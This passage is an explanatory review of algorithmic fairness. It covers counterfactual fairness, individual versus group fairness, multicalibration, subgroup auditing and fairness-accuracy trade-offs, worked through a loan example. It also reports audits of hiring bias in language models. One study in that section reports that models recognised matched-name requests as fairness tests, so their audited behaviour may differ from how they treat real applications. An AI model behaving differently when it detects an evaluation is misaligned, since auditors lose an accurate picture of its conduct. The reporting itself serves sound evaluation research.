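The researchers illustrate this with 100,000 hypothetical applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and test score. The best policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance. Suppose the kind of applicant with the best chance of admission has a 70% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires that her possible counterparts of the other race also have an average chance of 70%. None of them can have more, so all of them have exactly 70%. Since a counterpart could have any test score, this covers everyone of the other race, and the same argument in reverse covers everyone of her own race. A different policy would produce more graduates and also admit more students from the target group.

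The proof fails if changing an applicant's race would shift every test score by the same amount, as happens to incomes in the equation above. The college could then use a separate cut-off for each race, with the cut-offs differing by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely in practice.

Silva's position suggests another reply to the theorem, which applies counterfactual fairness to decisions. He holds that the criterion restricts predictions, and that a college may pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from some background, when it turns predictions into decisions. But this reply weakens the criterion considerably, because applicants care mostly about the decision.

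The theorem assumes that stakeholders value only graduation and diversity, so it also leaves out anyone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to influence admissions. Such a person could prefer the lottery, though few would accept it for a medical school. Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the criteria and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity among the aims. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) accepts their finding and proposes a different causal measure, based on how decisions affect people's lives, that many undominated policies can satisfy.

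### Whether race and sex can change on their own

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagrams themselves. An arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that sex and its effects are separate, so that either could change without the other. They compare this with drawing an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". If all Catholics began attending synagogue on Saturdays instead, the diagram would treat Catholicism as unchanged, with one of its effects switched off, even though Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. In the same way, they argue, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so a model that changes an applicant's sex and keeps everything else about society fixed describes nothing real.

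Kusner and colleagues had already replied to the related worry that nobody can manipulate a person's race. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which could be made separately even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva is harsher and compares people who deny that race can be a cause to "Merchants of Doubt". But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say explicitly that their objection is not about practical difficulty, so neither reply fully answers it. Their objection is most damaging to path-specific fairness, which depends on separating the causal paths from a sensitive attribute to a decision. If the link between women and certain departments is part of what sex means in a society, approving that link as a free choice dismisses by assumption much of what critics of discrimination object to.

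They would keep the diagrams but use them to show which practices and beliefs make up a social category, so that people can argue about which of these a decision may rely on. This helps a court ask better questions but does not give a lender a condition to check.

The objection is weaker when only a decision maker's belief about someone's race changes. An experimenter can alter that belief by changing the name on an application.

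### Name-swap audits of language models

Economists have long sent employers fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In a large American experiment, firms called back applicants with typically white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the design with 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

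GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these gaps are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models to behave. This is plausible, but their evidence about older models comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo.

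The direction of the bias can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-white candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. That study stated each candidate's race outright.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five more recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked the models to rate applicants one at a time, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference, or more. The study could still have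 missed small gaps, especially in the lending and triage rankings.

When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. An audit that uses plainly matched applications may therefore reveal little about how a model treats real ones.

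Names are also a weak signal of race, and they suggest social class too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models have made racist judgements from dialect alone, which swapping names does not change.

Even a perfect name swap would test less than counterfactual fairness requires, because it leaves the rest of the application unchanged. Some descriptions of the criterion, such as the one in the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), obscure this difference by requiring the same loan decision for an applicant of another race "provided all other attributes remain constant". In Kusner and colleagues' definition, the attributes that race affects change too.

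A lender can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. If an auditor puts a typical group A name on the application of the woman who earns $45,000, her income stays the same, so the original score of 35 + X is 80% under either name. The lender passes the audit, even though it would have approved her had she grown up in group A. A lender that used the counterfactually fair score and inferred applicants' groups from their names would fail the audit, because it would give her 90% under her own name and 80% under the other.

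## Whether group and individual fairness conflict, and criteria in between

A score that compensates group B for a disadvantage gives different results to applicants in different groups with identical finances. Requiring equal selection rates often has the same effect, which is why many researchers say group and individual fairness conflict.

In the example of the lender with three possible scores, 40 applicants in group A score 90%, 40 score 50% and 20 score 20%. In group B, the numbers are 10, 10 and 80. If the lender approves everyone who scores 90%, it approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B. To approve 40% of group B too, it would have to approve everyone in that group who scores 50% and some who score 20%. An applicant who scores 50% would then get a loan in group B but not in group A.

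### The earthmover theorem

Individual fairness limits the gap between two people's chances of approval to the distance between them on a similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues showed that the largest gap in selection rates this rule allows between two groups is the earthmover distance between them. This is the least work needed to turn one group's distribution over the possible scores into the other's, where work is the share of the distribution moved times the distance it travels.

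In the example, if the metric is the difference in scores, making group A's scores match group B's requires moving 30% of group A from a score of 90% to 20%, and another 30% from 50% to 20%. The work is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.30.

In general, let h(x, y) be the share moved from x to y. The earthmover distance is the smallest possible value of

Σ h(x, y) d(x, y),

where the shares leaving each x must add up to its share of group A, and the shares arriving at each y to its share of group B. If no two people are more than 1 apart, and total variation measures the difference in treatment, the theorem states that

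the largest gap in selection rates under any individually fair rule = the earthmover distance between the groups.

The proof uses the plan for moving the earth, which pairs members of group A with members of group B. Under a fair rule, the two people in a pair have chances of selection that differ by no more than the distance between them. The groups' selection rates therefore differ by no more than the average distance over all pairs, which is the earthmover distance. The theory of linear programming implies that some fair rule reaches this limit. The lender's most profitable fair rule has approval chances of 70%, 30% and 0%. It approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B on average, and this 30-point gap is the largest the theorem allows.

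If group B had 30, 40 and 30 applicants at the three scores, the distance would be only 0.07, and the groups' selection rates under any fair rule would differ by at most 7 percentage points. Individual fairness thus guarantees nearly equal selection rates if and only if the earthmover distance between the groups is small. Equal base rates do not guarantee this. Suppose everyone in group A scores 50%, while half of group B scores 20% and half scores 80%. Both groups average 50%, but the distance between them is 0.30. A fair rule could give people who score 80% a 30% chance of approval and everyone else none, which would approve 15% of group B and nobody in group A.

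### The cost of satisfying both

A large distance allows a gap but does not require one. The lender could satisfy both criteria by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, but this would ignore who will repay.

As before, the lender earns 45 on a repaid loan and loses 55 on a default. Since 45% of applicants would repay, lending to one at random loses 10 on average, so the best uniform rule is to refuse everyone. Rules that use the scores cannot do better than this if they satisfy both criteria. If people with the same score have the same chance of a loan regardless of group, equal selection rates require the chance for applicants who score 20% to be halfway between the chances for those who score 90% and 50%. Half of all applicants score 20%, and the lender's losses on them cancel everything it earns on those who score 90%.

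| Requirement | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Highest expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 1,750 |
| Individual fairness | 40% | 10% | 1,150 |
| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% | 1,000 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the third row, the lender approves half of the people in group A who score 90%, chosen by lottery, and everyone in group B who scores 90% or 50%. So a decision can satisfy both kinds of fairness, but it can't also be useful, at least when the groups are this far apart.

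### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues also explain why somemight insist on equal selection even where individual fairness does not produce it. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A bank shows good offers to people with high scores and worse offers to the rest, which individual fairness permits. A hostile bank could replace the worse offer with an insulting message that drives customers away. It would lose 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority while still treating similar people alike.

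Their remedy, which they call fair affirmative action, forces equal selection but keeps the treatment of similar people as close as it can. For the loan example, it has four steps:

1. Match each applicant in group B with a mixture of applicants in group A, so that group B as a whole is spread over group A evenly. Keep the total distance as small as possible, and give similar members of group B similar matches.
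2. Add the lender's expected profit or loss on each applicant in group B to that of her matches.
3. Find the most profitable individually fair rule for group A alone, using these combined figures.
4. Give each applicant in group B the average chance of her matches.

The best matching pairs group B's 90% scorers with group A's. It gives group B's 50% scorers a mixture of 60% people who score 90% and 40% people who score 50%. For those who score 20%, the mixture is 30%, 45% and 25% from the three levels. The resulting chances of approval are:

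| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 0% | 24% |
| 20% | 0% | 12% |

The lender approves 16% of each group and expects a profit of 352. The rule is individually fair within each group but not between them, since an applicant who scores 50% has a 24% chance of approval in one group and none in the other. A member of group B may be treated differently from someone in group A by more than their distance allows. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest such excess for each member of group B, averaged over the group, cannot exceed the average distance in the matching. Here the average excess is 12 points, and the limit is 30.

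Relaxing the condition only between groups makes most sense when comparisons between groups are less reliable than comparisons within them, as may well be true of credit files. Dwork and colleagues mention changing the metric to bring the groups close together as another way to reach equal selection. The strongest applicants in group B would then count as similar to the strongest in group A, on the view that the records miss potential that people in group B lacked the resources to develop. If that view is right, the original conflict came from a bad metric.

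### Binns's argument

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, takes this thought much further, arguing that the conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly and not from a clash of principles. Researchers tend to associate individual fairness with consistency, the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, and group fairness with egalitarianism, which in one common version holds that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. But a lender cannot tell from consistency alone which cases are alike. An egalitarian can answer that question and build the answer into the metric.

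One of his examples is a bank whose records show that men repay more reliably than women. Suppose the bank discovers that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines. A woman with two late payments on file may then be as reliable as a man with one. The bank could adjust the metric to reflect this, or it could equalize approval rates, and it would have the same reason for either. If it found instead that the difference came entirely from people's free choices, it could leave the metric alone or require only that its scores be calibrated for both sexes. Binns pairs the measures like this:

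| Why the groups' records differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Equal selection rates |

On this account, the familiar conflict appears when someone takes the individual measure from one row and the group measure from the other.

Binns also rejects the defence that individual fairness at least treats people as individuals. An individually fair model still scores an applicant by the outcomes of earlier borrowers with the same features, so in effect it applies a group rule to very small groups. Anyone who objects to all such generalisation is objecting to the use of any model.

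### Two assumptions about the data

Binns's two rows correspond to a distinction that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, had made precise. They separate the qualities on which a decision ought to depend, which they call the construct space, from the measurements available, the observed space. For a college, determination might belong to the first and a score on a questionnaire about determination to the second. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues give exact versions of the two mentioned earlier:

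- "What you see is what you get" means that the distance between any two people in the records is close to the true distance between them.
- "We're all equal" means that the earthmover distance between the groups' true qualities is close to zero, so any large gap in the records comes from the way those qualities were measured.

Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the records are accurate, a lender that treats people with similar records similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. If the groups are equal in reality, a lender that gives both similar decisions avoids adding a gap between them.

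The earthmover theorem shows why the conflict then disappears. If the groups really are equal, individual fairness under the true metric already guarantees nearly equal selection rates. If the records are accurate and the groups differ, a gap in selection rates is not evidence of errors in the lender's data. There can still be another reason to want equal rates. Friedler and colleagues note that "we're all equal" can also express a decision to treat groups as equal because the differences between them come from causes outside people's control.

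Either assumption does harm if it is wrong. If group A is more likely to repay, a lender that assumes equality will refuse some of its members and approve less reliable applicants from group B. If the records are biased, a lender that trusts them passes the bias on. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions cannot both be true when recorded outcomes differ between groups. Both can be false, however, if biased records explain only part of the difference. Suppose half of the 30-point gap in the loan example comes from faulty records. The groups' true chances of repaying would then still differ by 15 points on average, so neither assumption would be right.

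Binns argues convincingly that the principles are compatible, but the practical dispute remains, now over the choice of metric. He concedes that a man refused under the adjusted metric could still object that the bank had lent to a less qualified woman. His answer is that this man disagrees with the bank about the cause of the gap. This is some progress, because evidence about how clerks treated late payments can help establish the cause of the gap, but not which formula defines fairness. Such evidence will often be insufficient, however, and *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that the construct space in Friedler and colleagues' model is unknowable.

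Some of the conflict also remains when people agree about the cause. An adjustment for a whole group is based on an average, so a man whose own clerk was strict would lose points for leniency he never received. Injustice can also lower people's real chances of repaying, as it did for the business owner with prejudiced customers. Adjusting the metric does not settle who should bear that loss.

### How far a lender can go towards both

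Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, keep the metric fixed and ask how much equality it allows. They take the scores a model has already produced and change them as little as possible, measured by the average squared change, so that every group has the same distribution of scores. With two groups of equal size, people at the same percentile of their own groups both receive the average of their two scores. For example, if group B's scores are distributed like group A's but are all 20 points lower, everyone in group A loses 10 points and everyone in group B gains 10.

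This breaks the original condition of individual fairness. Two people in different groups who start with the same score are at a distance of zero, but they end up 20 points apart. A partial adjustment also breaks the condition, because any change that depends on the group separates people who started with the same score. Xu and Strohmer prove that this method cannot avoid the conflict between group and individual fairness whenever the original scores are distributed differently across groups and any score could occur in any group.

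A looser version of individual fairness leaves more room. It requires only that people whose original scores are within ε of each other end up within δ. Full equality is then compatible with individual fairness if

no score moves by more than (δ − ε)/2.

This holds because two people start at most ε apart, and each person's score change can add at most (δ − ε)/2 to the gap. In the example, scores move by 10 points, so with ε = 5 the regulator would have to accept a δ of 25. If it accepted only 15, each score could move by 5 points. The lender could then make only half the adjustment, which would leave the groups 10 points apart.

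Xu and Strohmer applied this to predictions of law students' grades, with white and non-white students as the groups. They put the largest change to any prediction at 0.959 for a linear model and 1.250 for a neural network. The guarantee therefore covered full equality only if δ exceeded ε by about 1.9 for the linear model and 2.5 for the neural network. With a third of that difference, it covered the first third of the move toward full equality.

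These conditions are useful for planning, but the looser criterion lacks much of the appeal of individual fairness, because the treatment of two applicants with identical scores can differ by almost δ based on their group. The method also has the weakness of any metric taken from the model's own scores.

### What tests of hybrid methods have found

Developers have built a number of methods that pursue both kinds of fairness at once. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review 16 works on the subject, published up to 2025. The most common approach trains a model to minimise

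prediction loss + λ₁ × (gap between groups) + λ₂ × (differences in treatment between similar people),

where the developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Other methods relabel the training data, or change only the decisions that fall close to the cut-off.

Existing results give little indication of how severe the trade-off is. The review cites work in which improving group fairness made individual fairness worse, and a method whose inventors suggest that some of the conflict comes from biased data. It does not combine the studies to estimate how much individual fairness a lender would lose by closing a gap of a given size between groups. Papers on single methods tend to report favourable results. For example, *Individual Fairness with Group Awareness Under Uncertainty* (Wang, Dzuong and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method was fairer than existing ones, with competitive predictive performance,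 on four datasets in which some outcomes were still unknown.

The evidence is also narrow. In the review's table, nine of the 16 works use the same dataset on American incomes, nine use one on German credit and eight use COMPAS. Only 56% have public code, and only one study systematically compares fairness, accuracy and computing requirements. A deeper problem is that the review defines similarity by people's non-sensitive features, without adjusting for group. In Binns's terms, combining this metric with equal selection rates means treating the records as trustworthy for individual fairness but not for group fairness, so some trade-off is almost certain to appear.

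### Fair to each group, unfair to a combination

Another response is to keep comparing groups, but many more of them. Dwork and colleagues had already warned that treating groups equally overall does not guarantee equal treatment of their subgroups. For example, an advertiser could show a product equally often to two groups, but only to people who want it in one group and only to people who don't in the other.

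Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a starker example. A population consists of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model approves only Black men and white women:

| Share approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

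An auditor who compared races and then sexes would find no gap, even though the model refuses every Black woman. This can happen by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes but still left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues therefore require a rule to be fair to every subgroup in a large collection. For equal selection rates, the condition is that for each subgroup g,

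(share of the population in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. For Black women in the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The same definition works for false positive and false negative rates, except that the share then counts only people with the relevant outcome.

The collection cannot include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect model performs terribly on the subgroup of people it gets wrong, and no auditor could have identified them in advance. Kearns and colleagues limit the collection to subgroups with a fairly simple description using the sensitive attributes, such as "Black and female and over 60". Even so, 18 yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 full combinations, and checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical.

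### The auditor and the learner

Kearns and colleagues found that an auditor can turn this search into an ordinary prediction problem. The auditor ignores income and debts and tries to predict the lender's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. In the table, guessing from race alone or sex alone does no better than a coin toss, but guessing that the lender refuses Black women and approves everyone else is right 75% of the time. When the lender approves half of all applicants, the auditor can beat chance exactly when some subgroup's approval rate differs from the overall rate, and any guess that beats chance identifies such a subgroup.

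This equivalence probably means that no fast audit can guarantee finding the worst subgroup, because computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method solves such prediction problems in every case. In practice, standard learning methods often work well on these problems, and auditors can use them.

To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set two programs against each other. Suppose the aim is to equalize the share of repayers whom the lender refuses:

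1. The learner trains a model that makes as few mistakes as possible.
2. The auditor looks for the subgroup that violates the condition most. If its repayers face too many refusals, the auditor attaches a penalty to it.
3. The learner trains a new model with the penalty included. Refusing a repayer from that subgroup now costs more, and refusing any other repayer costs slightly less.
4. The two programs repeat these steps, taking account of all earlier rounds. At the end, the lender keeps the whole set of models and draws one at random to make each decision.

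The random draw matters because the learner's successive models may each be unfair to a different subgroup, while the unfairness evens out across the mixture. If the learner adds random noise to its costs, then after a manageable number of rounds the mixture provably comes close to the most accurate one that is fair to every subgroup. The proof assumes that both programs solve their prediction problems perfectly. Real programs do not, so the researchers' experiment used simple regressions and a faster version of the procedure with a weaker guarantee. On data about crime in American communities, with 18 sensitive attributes, this version roughly equalized false positive rates across a very large collection of subgroups and still made useful predictions.

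### Multicalibration

Equalizing error rates across more subgroups faces the same objections as equalizing them across two groups, such as infra-marginality. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) strengthens calibration instead. Ordinary calibration allows lenders to give everyone in a poor community that community's average score, and the stronger criterion is meant to prevent this.

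A model is multicalibrated for a collection of subgroups if it is approximately calibrated within each one. Among the members of a subgroup whom the model scores at v, the average chance of repaying must be within a small tolerance α of v. The subgroups may overlap, and their definitions may use any feature, not just sensitive ones.

The training method starts from any existing model and corrects it step by step. Suppose the lender gives all 100 applicants in group B a score of 30%. The collection includes the subgroup of ten applicants in group B with steady jobs and low debts, nine of whom would repay.

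1. The algorithm looks for a subgroup and a score at which the average outcome is too far from the score. It finds the ten applicants, who score 30% but repay 90% of the time.
2. It moves their scores to 90%.
3. It looks again. The other 90 people in group B still score 30%, but only 21 of them would repay, so it lowers their scores to about 23%.
4. It stops when no subgroup in the collection needs a correction.

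The process must end because every correction makes the model more accurate. For the ten applicants, the sum of squared errors falls from 4.5 to 0.9. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the process can start from any model and that the result is at least as accurate as that model, which is unusual for a fairness criterion. But finding the subgroup that needs correcting is as hard as the auditor's problem, so it cannot always be done quickly either.

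Multicalibration protects people only from careless analysis of the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that they do not address bias in the data itself. If a collection agency has wrongly recorded defaults in group B, the model will reproduce those errors in each subgroup where they occur. Multicalibration also does not equalize selection rates when the groups' recorded outcomes differ.

### Small subgroups, and which ones count

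Both criteria protect small subgroups poorly. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the subgroup's size. A lender that approved half of all applicants but refused every member of a subgroup making up 1% of them would score only 0.005, and would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set a minimum size for the subgroups they protect. Their simplest bound on the data required rises slowly with the number of subgroups, but grows 64-fold when the minimum size is halved. They improve on that bound, but no method can learn much about subgroups that have few examples in the data. If we divided the 200 loan applicants by five yes-or-no attributes, the 32 combinations would average about six members each, and an approval rate of 50% among six people has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points.

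Somebody must also choose the collection of groups, and could do so with a mechanical rule. Facebook's hate speech policy, as Kearns and colleagues describe it, protected any group defined by combining protected attributes, so it covered Black women separately from Black people and women. But such a rule misses people who are mistreated for a reason that is not on its list of attributes, or that nobody has recorded.

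Letting the algorithm use every feature creates the opposite problem. It will find subgroups that few people would consider victims of discrimination, such as tenants with two credit cards and a long commute. This hardly matters for multicalibration, since correcting the scores of an arbitrary subgroup still makes them more accurate. But to equalize selection or error rates for one more subgroup, a lender may have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would default, and it needs a better reason for that than an algorithm's ability to describe the subgroup.

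## Fairness as one objective among several

Equalizing rates for one more subgroup can cost a lender correct decisions, and correct decisions are only one of the things it wants. It may also want a small gap in selection rates, consistent treatment of similar applicants, privacy for the people in its records and a model that is cheap to run. One model is rarely best on every count. Many researchers therefore treat fairness as one objective among several, using mathematics that engineers and economists already apply to conflicting aims. (The objectives can also stand for different people, each of whom wants the model to work well for them, which raises separate questions.)

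### Dominance and the Pareto front

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If f₁, …, f_m are quantities that the lender wants to make small, rule y dominates rule x when

f_i(y) ≤ f_i(x) for every i, and f_i(y) < f_i(x) for at least one i.

An option that no other option dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the set of all such options is the Pareto front. Here are the three loan rules on two objectives, with a fourth rule for comparison:

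| Rule | Correct decisions | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | 85% | 28 points |
| Rule 1 | 80% | 18 points |
| Rule 3 | 73% | 0 points |
| Refuse everyone | 55% | 0 points |

Of these four rules, Rules 1, 2 and 3 are Pareto optimal, since each has a smaller gap than any rule that is more accurate. Rule 3 dominates refusing everyone because it also has a gap of zero and is more accurate. But no rule beats refusing everyone on both objectives, because no gap can be smaller than zero. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, call such a rule weakly Pareto optimal. Some search methods guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, so they can return a rule as bad as refusing everyone.

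### The rule that no weighted sum picks

The most common way to handle two objectives is to merge them into one number. The lender chooses a weight λ for each point of the gap and picks the rule with the highest value of

accuracy − λ × gap.

With weight λ, Rule 1 scores 80 − 18λ, Rule 2 scores 85 − 28λ and Rule 3 scores 73. Rule 1 beats Rule 2 only if λ is above 0.5, and beats Rule 3 only if λ is below about 0.39, so the lender never picks Rule 1, even though no other rule in the table dominates it. The lender picks Rule 2 when λ is below about 0.43 and Rule 3 when it is above.

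On a graph of accuracy against the gap, the straight line from Rule 2 to Rule 3 passes through 80.7% at a gap of 18 points, and Rule 1 lies just below it, at 80%. A weighted sum misses Rule 1 because it can find only points on the outer edge of the front, not points where the front dips inward. A lender that raised λ little by little would see the gap jump from 28 points to zero, and might wrongly conclude that no rule lay in between. According to Wei and Niethammer, almost all methods that build fairness into training use a weighted sum, so they can miss such rules too.

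The lender can also reach the line by choosing at random between Rules 2 and 3 for each applicant in group B, applying Rule 2 with probability 9/14 (64%) and Rule 3 otherwise. Both rules treat group A alike, so no random choice is needed there. On average, the lender approves 38 people in group B, as under Rule 1, but 24.7 of them would repay, compared with 24 under Rule 1. The gap is 18 points and the accuracy is 80.7%, so this mix dominates Rule 1. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) note in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, in general, once a decision maker may use chance, the achievable combinations of usefulness and gap form a polygon with no dents.

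With the coin, two people in group B with identical files may get different decisions by chance, a drawback the table doesn't show. The lender also loses Rule 1's equal error rates, approving 82.4% of repayers in group B and 80% in group A. If the lender added the gap in error rates as a third objective, Rule 1 would return to the front.

### Ways to search for the front

Real models have thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, so a developer cannot list every option and cross out the dominated ones. Wei and Niethammer recommend replacing the weighted sum with the Chebyshev method, which looks at how far each objective falls short of its best achievable value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. For the loan rules, this means minimising

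max(w₁ × accuracy lost, w₂ × gap),

where the accuracy lost is measured from 85%. With weights of 3 and 1, Rule 2 scores 28, Rule 3 scores 36, and Rule 1 scores 18, the larger of 15 and 18. The method therefore picks Rule 1. With suitable weights it can reach every point on the front, at no extra computing cost, but some of the options it returns may be only weakly optimal. Evenly spaced weights also tend to produce models that are bunched together on the front, leaving other stretches bare.

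Another approach caps one objective and optimises the other. A lender that maximises accuracy with a gap of at most 20 points gets Rule 1 from the table, and one that allows at most 10 points gets Rule 3. The developer has to choose the cap in advance, often without knowing how much a slightly looser one would improve the other objective. Selection rates jump whenever somebody crosses the cut-off, which makes the gap hard to optimise directly, so developers usually cap a smoother substitute, such as the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score. A model can be optimal for the substitute without being optimal for the gap. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021) warn in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* that methods of this kind may end up at points that are not on the front. Liu and Vicente (2020) ran one such method with many different caps in *Accuracy and Fairness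 Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, and 70–80% of the resulting models were dominated.

Multi-gradient methods avoid setting weights or caps in advance. A gradient gives the small change in a model's parameters that would improve one objective fastest. The algorithm combines the gradients of all the objectives into a direction that improves every one of them, takes a step and repeats until no such direction exists. That produces one model. To trace the whole front, Liu and Vicente's version works on a list:

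1. It starts with five random models.
2. It takes several steps from each model, using random batches of data, so that one model gives rise to several different ones.
3. It deletes every dominated model from the list.
4. It repeats this until the list has more than 1,500 models or the steps run out.

Kamani and colleagues developed a related algorithm that finds one model on the front and can then move along it towards the balance the decision maker prefers. These methods also need smooth objectives, so Liu and Vicente still relied on the covariance. For complex models, the methods are guaranteed only to find a model that no small change would improve on every objective, so a much better model may exist further away.

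Liu and Vicente compared their multi-gradient algorithm with the cap method on 40 datasets, half artificial and half drawn from a standard dataset of 45,222 American adults. The task in the adult data is to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The cap method's models were slightly less likely to be dominated, but the multi-gradient models covered the front more evenly and took less computing time. In the income data, the developer could nearly close the gap between men and women in positive predictions by giving up about 1.5% of accuracy.

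The COMPAS data were harder. The most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of the white defendants who did not. At the other end of the front, the rates were 28% and 23%. The covariance used as a substitute for the gap between these rates had reached zero there, but a gap of five percentage points remained. The models were also trained and tested on the same defendants, so the results for new defendants could be worse.

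### Three or more objectives

The same algorithm can handle more objectives. Liu and Vicente applied it to the income data with accuracy, a gap between the sexes and a gap between races as the objectives, and found that reducing one gap did not hinder reducing the other. In the COMPAS data, they combined accuracy with the gap in selection rates and the gap in error rates just described. These two gaps mostly shrank together as accuracy fell, and conflicted slightly only at middling levels of accuracy.

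Privacy and interpretability are often added to the list of objectives, and *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) surveys how they interact with fairness. Accuracy has to stay on the list because a model that gives everyone the same answer is useless, even though it is perfectly fair by most definitions, is easy to understand and reveals nothing about the people in its training data. The survey's examples include the 2020 US census, for which officials added random noise to the published figures to protect privacy. Later research found that the noise could distort how money is divided between school districts. An error of ten children matters much more to a district with 100 children than to one with 10,000. In another of the survey's examples, customers complained in 2019 that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances. Leaving gender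 out of the algorithm's inputs was meant to protect privacy and fairness, but it made the complaints harder to check.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews methods that search a set of discrete options and can prove that their solution is the best one, which gradient methods cannot do. Such searches are slow in the worst case, but solvers for one widely used type of problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Many of these methods still cannot handle large models.

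Adding objectives also makes dominance less informative. A model that scores strictly better than all others on one objective stays on the Pareto front however badly it does on the rest, so dominance rules out few models when there are many objectives.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

In the loan example, closing the gap lowers accuracy by 12 points. There are good reasons to doubt that fairness generally requires a large loss of accuracy, although much of the research on trade-offs assumes it does.

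The most direct evidence comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that could help only some of the people who needed it:

- A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most at risk of being jailed again.
- San José, California, had too few inspectors to visit all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties each year.
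- El Salvador's education ministry could not afford to support every pupil at risk of dropping out. The model had to pick the 10,000 at highest risk in one region.
- For DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects, the researchers imagined a service that would advise 1,000 projects likely to miss their targets.

The researchers measured fairness by the true positive rate, here the share of people in need whom the programme would reach. Without correction, this rate was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas data, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. They then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalize these rates while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs using one period's data and tested them on a later period. The disparities shrank substantially in all four settings. Precision, the share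 of places that went to people in need, changed by less than one percentage point in each, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

One likely explanation is that many people just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same estimated need. Replacing someone with a 50% chance of needing help by someone with a 48% chance barely lowers the number of people in need the programme can expect to reach. The models still found people in need at two to four times the rate of random selection, so an arbitrary choice would not have done as well.

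The result may not carry over to lending. These programmes offered help, and the criterion was equal true positive rates, which is less demanding than equal selection rates when base rates differ. The same researchers built the models in all four settings. The correction was also less reliable for smaller groups. In Kansas, the results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied much more over time than those for Black people.

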